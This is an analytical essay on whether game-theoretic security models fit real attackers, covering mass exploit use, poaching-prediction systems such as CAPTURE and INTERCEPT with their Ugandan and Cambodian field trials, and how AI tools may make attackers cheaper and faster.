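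These choices are consistent with a rational mass attacker. He responds to slow patching across a whole population of machines, and he weighs the effort of changing his methods. A security game that leaves out this effort predicts that he will switch to any better option at once. A defender who relies on that prediction will spread her work over thousands of flaws that nobody is attacking. Allodi and colleagues suggest that blocking the few exploits in circulation may sometimes protect a system better than updating all of its software, although this won't stop an intruder who uses an exploit of his own.

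### Poachers and the failure of fitted behavioural models

Wildlife parks are one of the few settings where researchers can test game-theoretic models against repeated, physical attacks. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), from Milind Tambe's group, predicts where poachers will strike and plans patrols accordingly. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) explains that early versions of PAWS scored each place by a weighted sum of its features, much like the SUQR model, which had done well in laboratory games.

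By 2016 this approach had developed into CAPTURE, a model with two layers. The first estimates the probability that poachers attack a square kilometre, based on its animals, terrain, patrols and past attacks, and the second estimates the probability that rangers notice the attack. Both layers have to be learned from the same data, and CAPTURE sometimes fitted the few recorded attacks with a high probability of attack nearly everywhere and a low probability of detection. In some runs it gave 80% of the park an attack probability of almost 100%.

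Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, replaced an earlier model with INTERCEPT, which makes no assumption about how poachers weigh risk against reward. It has five decision trees, each a set of yes-or-no rules about a square's features, and predicts an attack if at least three of them do. Two of the trees also consider whether a square is next to squares with predicted attacks. Another two are penalised less for predicting poaching where rangers recorded none, since the rangers may have missed it.

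The researchers trained both systems on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, starting in 2003, and tested them on the following year:

| Test year | Model | Predicted squares where rangers recorded poaching | Recorded poaching squares that it predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | CAPTURE | 25% | 39% |
| 2014 | INTERCEPT | 37% | 45% |
| 2015 | CAPTURE | 13% | 63% |
| 2015 | INTERCEPT | 63% | 41% |

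INTERCEPT is probably somewhat less accurate than its figures suggest. Kar and colleagues compared 41 models on the same two test years, and the best result among so many is usually partly due to luck. They also removed about 10% of the test data because it contradicted the training data. This improved every model's results, but rangers can't exclude such areas from a park. Still, the gap in 2015 is large, and several attempts to fix CAPTURE failed.

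A model of human choice that fits data from the laboratory games can easily be too complex for data from a park. Players in the games made many choices among a few targets, with the payoffs displayed on a screen, while a park provides only a few uncertain observations spread over 2,522 squares. INTERCEPT was also easier to explain to park staff, who could read its rules and judge whether they made sense.

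### Records from where rangers walk

Rangers can record poaching only where they patrol, and even there they miss most of it. Suppose poachers set snares in 20% of the squares in both the north and the south of a park. Rangers search the north thoroughly and find snares in 80% of the squares that have them, but they pass through the south quickly and find snares in only 20% of such squares. Their records show poaching in 16% of northern squares and 4% of southern ones. A program that treats these records as complete will send even more patrols north, and the next records will seem to confirm that this was right.

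Finding snares proves that poachers were there, but finding none is weak evidence that they weren't unless the search was thorough. In the south, a square where rangers found nothing still has a 17% chance of containing snares, compared with 20% before they looked. In the north, the chance falls to about 5%.

Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, used this difference to correct the data. They trained a series of models, each on data that included every find but left out empty reports from patrols shorter than a certain distance. They then combined the models, using the weights that predicted best. This raised their main accuracy measure by 0.1 on average, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

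They also had the program estimate how uncertain each prediction was. If *g* is the predicted chance of finding poaching in a square and *ν* is the uncertainty, both of which depend on how far rangers patrol there, the planner values the square at

*U* = *g* − β*gν*

where β sets how strongly it avoids uncertainty. Xu and colleagues say that this increases the detection of snares by 30% on average, but no ranger found those extra snares. The figure compares two plans using the formula above, which one of the plans was designed to maximise, so that plan could not have lost. Avoiding uncertain squares also keeps rangers away from the places where the records are thinnest. Xu and colleagues note that a park could use the same estimates to send patrols there deliberately.

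### Field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

In INTERCEPT's first field test, rangers spent a month patrolling two areas of Queen Elizabeth park, each about nine square kilometres, where patrols had been rare. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, ten antelope snares not yet set and one active snare. Kar and colleagues counted 25 signs of illegal activity, about ten times the monthly average for the area. Nineteen were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Without them the count is 6, against an average of about 2. The extra patrols alone could explain that difference, and Xu and colleagues call the trial inconclusive because it had no control group.

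In a later eight-month test in the same park, rangers went to 27 areas with high or low predicted risk, according to *AI for Social Impact*. Xu and colleagues then ran larger tests in two other parks, Murchison Falls in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, sorted them into three levels of predicted risk and did not tell the rangers the levels. In Srepok, 72 rangers in teams of eight covered five blocks of nine square kilometres at each level.

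| Park and dates | Predicted risk | Squares patrolled | Squares with poaching | Distance patrolled per square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov 2017–Mar 2018 | High | 54 | 23 (43%) | 5.0 km |
| | Medium | 55 | 12 (22%) | 2.1 km |
| | Low | 23 | 3 (13%) | 2.5 km |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 42 | 14 (33%) | 2.5 km |
| | Medium | 40 | 5 (13%) | 2.8 km |
| | Low | 36 | 0 | 2.3 km |

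The Murchison figures combine two trial periods, so a square patrolled in both counts twice. The differences between risk levels are statistically significant in both parks, but the result from Srepok, in Cambodia, is more convincing because patrol effort there was nearly equal across risk levels and the gap was just as clear. In Murchison, rangers covered about twice as much ground in each high-risk square as in the others. Per 100 kilometres patrolled, they found poaching in 8.6 high-risk squares, 10.4 medium-risk squares and 5.2 low-risk squares, so the extra effort may explain much of the gap between high and medium risk. A second trial in Srepok, in February and March 2019, gave a similar result, with poaching found in 7 of 22 high-risk squares and in none of the low-risk ones.

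Srepok's rangers removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with the usual 200 or 300. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between risk levels, because patrols vary for many reasons. For example, the park had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016.

These tests show that a computer can predict where poachers go, at least for a few months. Nobody compared game-theoretic patrols with another kind, so the tests do not show that such patrols reduce poaching. Like fraud records, the forecasts also reflect the defences in place when the data were collected, and poachers may move once rangers patrol where the forecasts predict poaching.

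### How poachers respond to patrols

Earlier attempts to measure this response had mostly been inconclusive. Xu, Perrault and colleagues, in *Game Theory on the Ground*, used patrol records from Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls between 2010 and 2016. Their model gives each square its own fixed attractiveness *a*ᵢ and estimates the chance of finding poaching there from

*a*ᵢ + β × (current patrolling) + γ × (past patrolling)

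which a logistic function turns into a probability. Including current patrolling matters because rangers who search harder find more. A negative γ means that past patrols deter poachers.

The effect of past patrols on poaching was negative in every version of the analysis. In Murchison, one standard deviation more patrolling in the previous three months lowered the odds of finding poaching by about 15%. Past finds had a stronger effect than distance patrolled in most comparisons. Xu and colleagues suggest that poachers notice patrols mainly when their snares disappear, since the two sides hardly ever meet. Only 111 of 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth were sightings of poachers. Poaching in a square was more likely when rangers had found more of it in the surrounding squares, which Xu and colleagues interpret as poachers moving to a neighboring square.

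The evidence for deterrence is stronger than the evidence for movement. Poaching that spreads through a district for some other reason would also link neighbouring squares. A square with unusually many finds in one year will tend to have fewer in the next, whatever the poachers think. The study also gives no margins of error, and its yearly estimates of β and γ are identical to three decimal places in the two parks, which is odd for places with very different rates of recorded poaching. Those figures need checking before the parks are treated as two separate confirmations.

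If the result holds, poachers learn from their own losses and adjust gradually, rather like a player who uses regret matching. Forecasts with fixed hot spots leave out this learning, and Stackelberg games assume that attackers are already fully informed. Rangers can use a forecast for a while, but they should expect it to become less useful as poachers adapt.

### Intruders who study the defence

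Groups that spend months attacking one organisation leave less evidence than mass attackers and poachers, who leave plenty. They also behave more like the attacker assumed in the models. Allodi and colleagues describe them as able to study a target closely, find vulnerabilities unknown to the defender and build the whole attack around that target. Such groups account for only a small share of attacks, but a single success can do far more damage than thousands of spam emails. Criminals who attack chip-and-PIN payment cards also update their few exploits quickly, so attackers motivated by profit are not always slow.

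Artificial intelligence is making this kind of preparation easier. *AI and Cybersecurity*, a November 2026 evidence review by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a case from June in which attackers used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. The agents looked for new techniques in published security research, tried them in test environments and reported the results. This is close to the search for a best response in PSRO, except that the attackers ran it against real products.

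In a quite different case from February, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to attack many devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The devices he got into had weak passwords and no second login check. AI let him reach more victims, but he still chose easy ones and used old methods, as Herley would expect. Both cases, which GAO drew from industry reports, show what attackers can now do but not how often they do it.

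Lower costs would make more attacks profitable. If an AI agent can find the dog's name for 10 cents instead of $2, the thief in the earlier example makes an average profit of 40 cents per person, and the weak password is no longer safe. If a new exploit costs $5,000 to develop instead of $50,000, it becomes profitable as soon as patches have closed 5% of the machines to the old one. Allodi and colleagues note that their model becomes the traditional model of an all-powerful attacker when the cost of a new exploit falls to zero. Even with cheap exploits, however, attackers may still find it difficult to turn access into money.

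### Ten hours or 800 days

Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, have used game theory to study how AI developers could release new models without attackers benefiting most. idw's October press release *Running with the Red Queen* (2026) explains that a public release gives both sides the same new ability to find vulnerabilities. Defenders must then write patches and persuade users to install them, while attackers can start at once. Christoph Landolt, one of the researchers, says that if attackers find flaws faster than users can update, the system starts to oscillate, and both releasing a patch and withholding it can do harm. He and his co-authors calculated how a staged release could give software vendors a head start.

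Landolt says that the time from a vulnerability's disclosure to an attack fell from about 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. He took these figures from a website called Zero Day Clock, as it stood "at one point", not from the CISPA model. He does not say which vulnerabilities the site counts or whether the figures are means or medians.

The ten-hour figure and the 800 days in the Symantec data measure different things, so both could be true even in the same year. The ten-hour figure is the time until the first attack anywhere, which depends on the fastest attacker in the world. The Symantec figure describes the attacks that typically reach an ordinary computer. One quick group can shorten the first figure without changing the second. The Symantec data are also more than a decade old, and no comparable study shows whether mass attackers have become faster since.

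Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which patching 90% of vulnerable systems could take more than six months. If users patched a constant share of the remaining machines each day and reached 90% in six months, they would have patched roughly 0.5% of machines after ten hours and 32% after a month. A month's head start would therefore help considerably, but only if the patch was ready on the first day, and most machines would still be vulnerable at the end of the month. The head start would help much less if attackers could get an equally capable model elsewhere.

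### Which attackers come close to the model

An attacker closely resembles the one in the model when he can observe the defence, can change his methods easily and cares about a particular target. State-backed intruders and well-prepared criminal groups often meet all three conditions. Against them, a defender has good reason to choose a strategy that limits her worst-case loss, as long as the model includes the attacks they might use.

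Senders of mass attacks usually meet none of the conditions. A defender can predict much of their behaviour from the previous year's attacks, and an equilibrium strategy that treats every known flaw as equally available to them wastes effort. Poachers meet some of the conditions. They care which places they target and respond to patrols, but they see little of the defence and learn about it slowly. Rangers do better against them by combining forecasts with some random patrols than by using a fixed map of hot spots or a full equilibrium calculation. The random patrols also supply data from places rangers would otherwise neglect.

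AI tools may lead many attackers to behave more as the model assumes, by making it easier to observe defences and adopt new methods. A security company could measure this by recording the time between its customers blocking a widely used exploit and a different one reaching the same machines. If that delay shrinks from years to days, last year's attacks will no longer reliably predict next year's, even for organisations that attackers haven't singled out.
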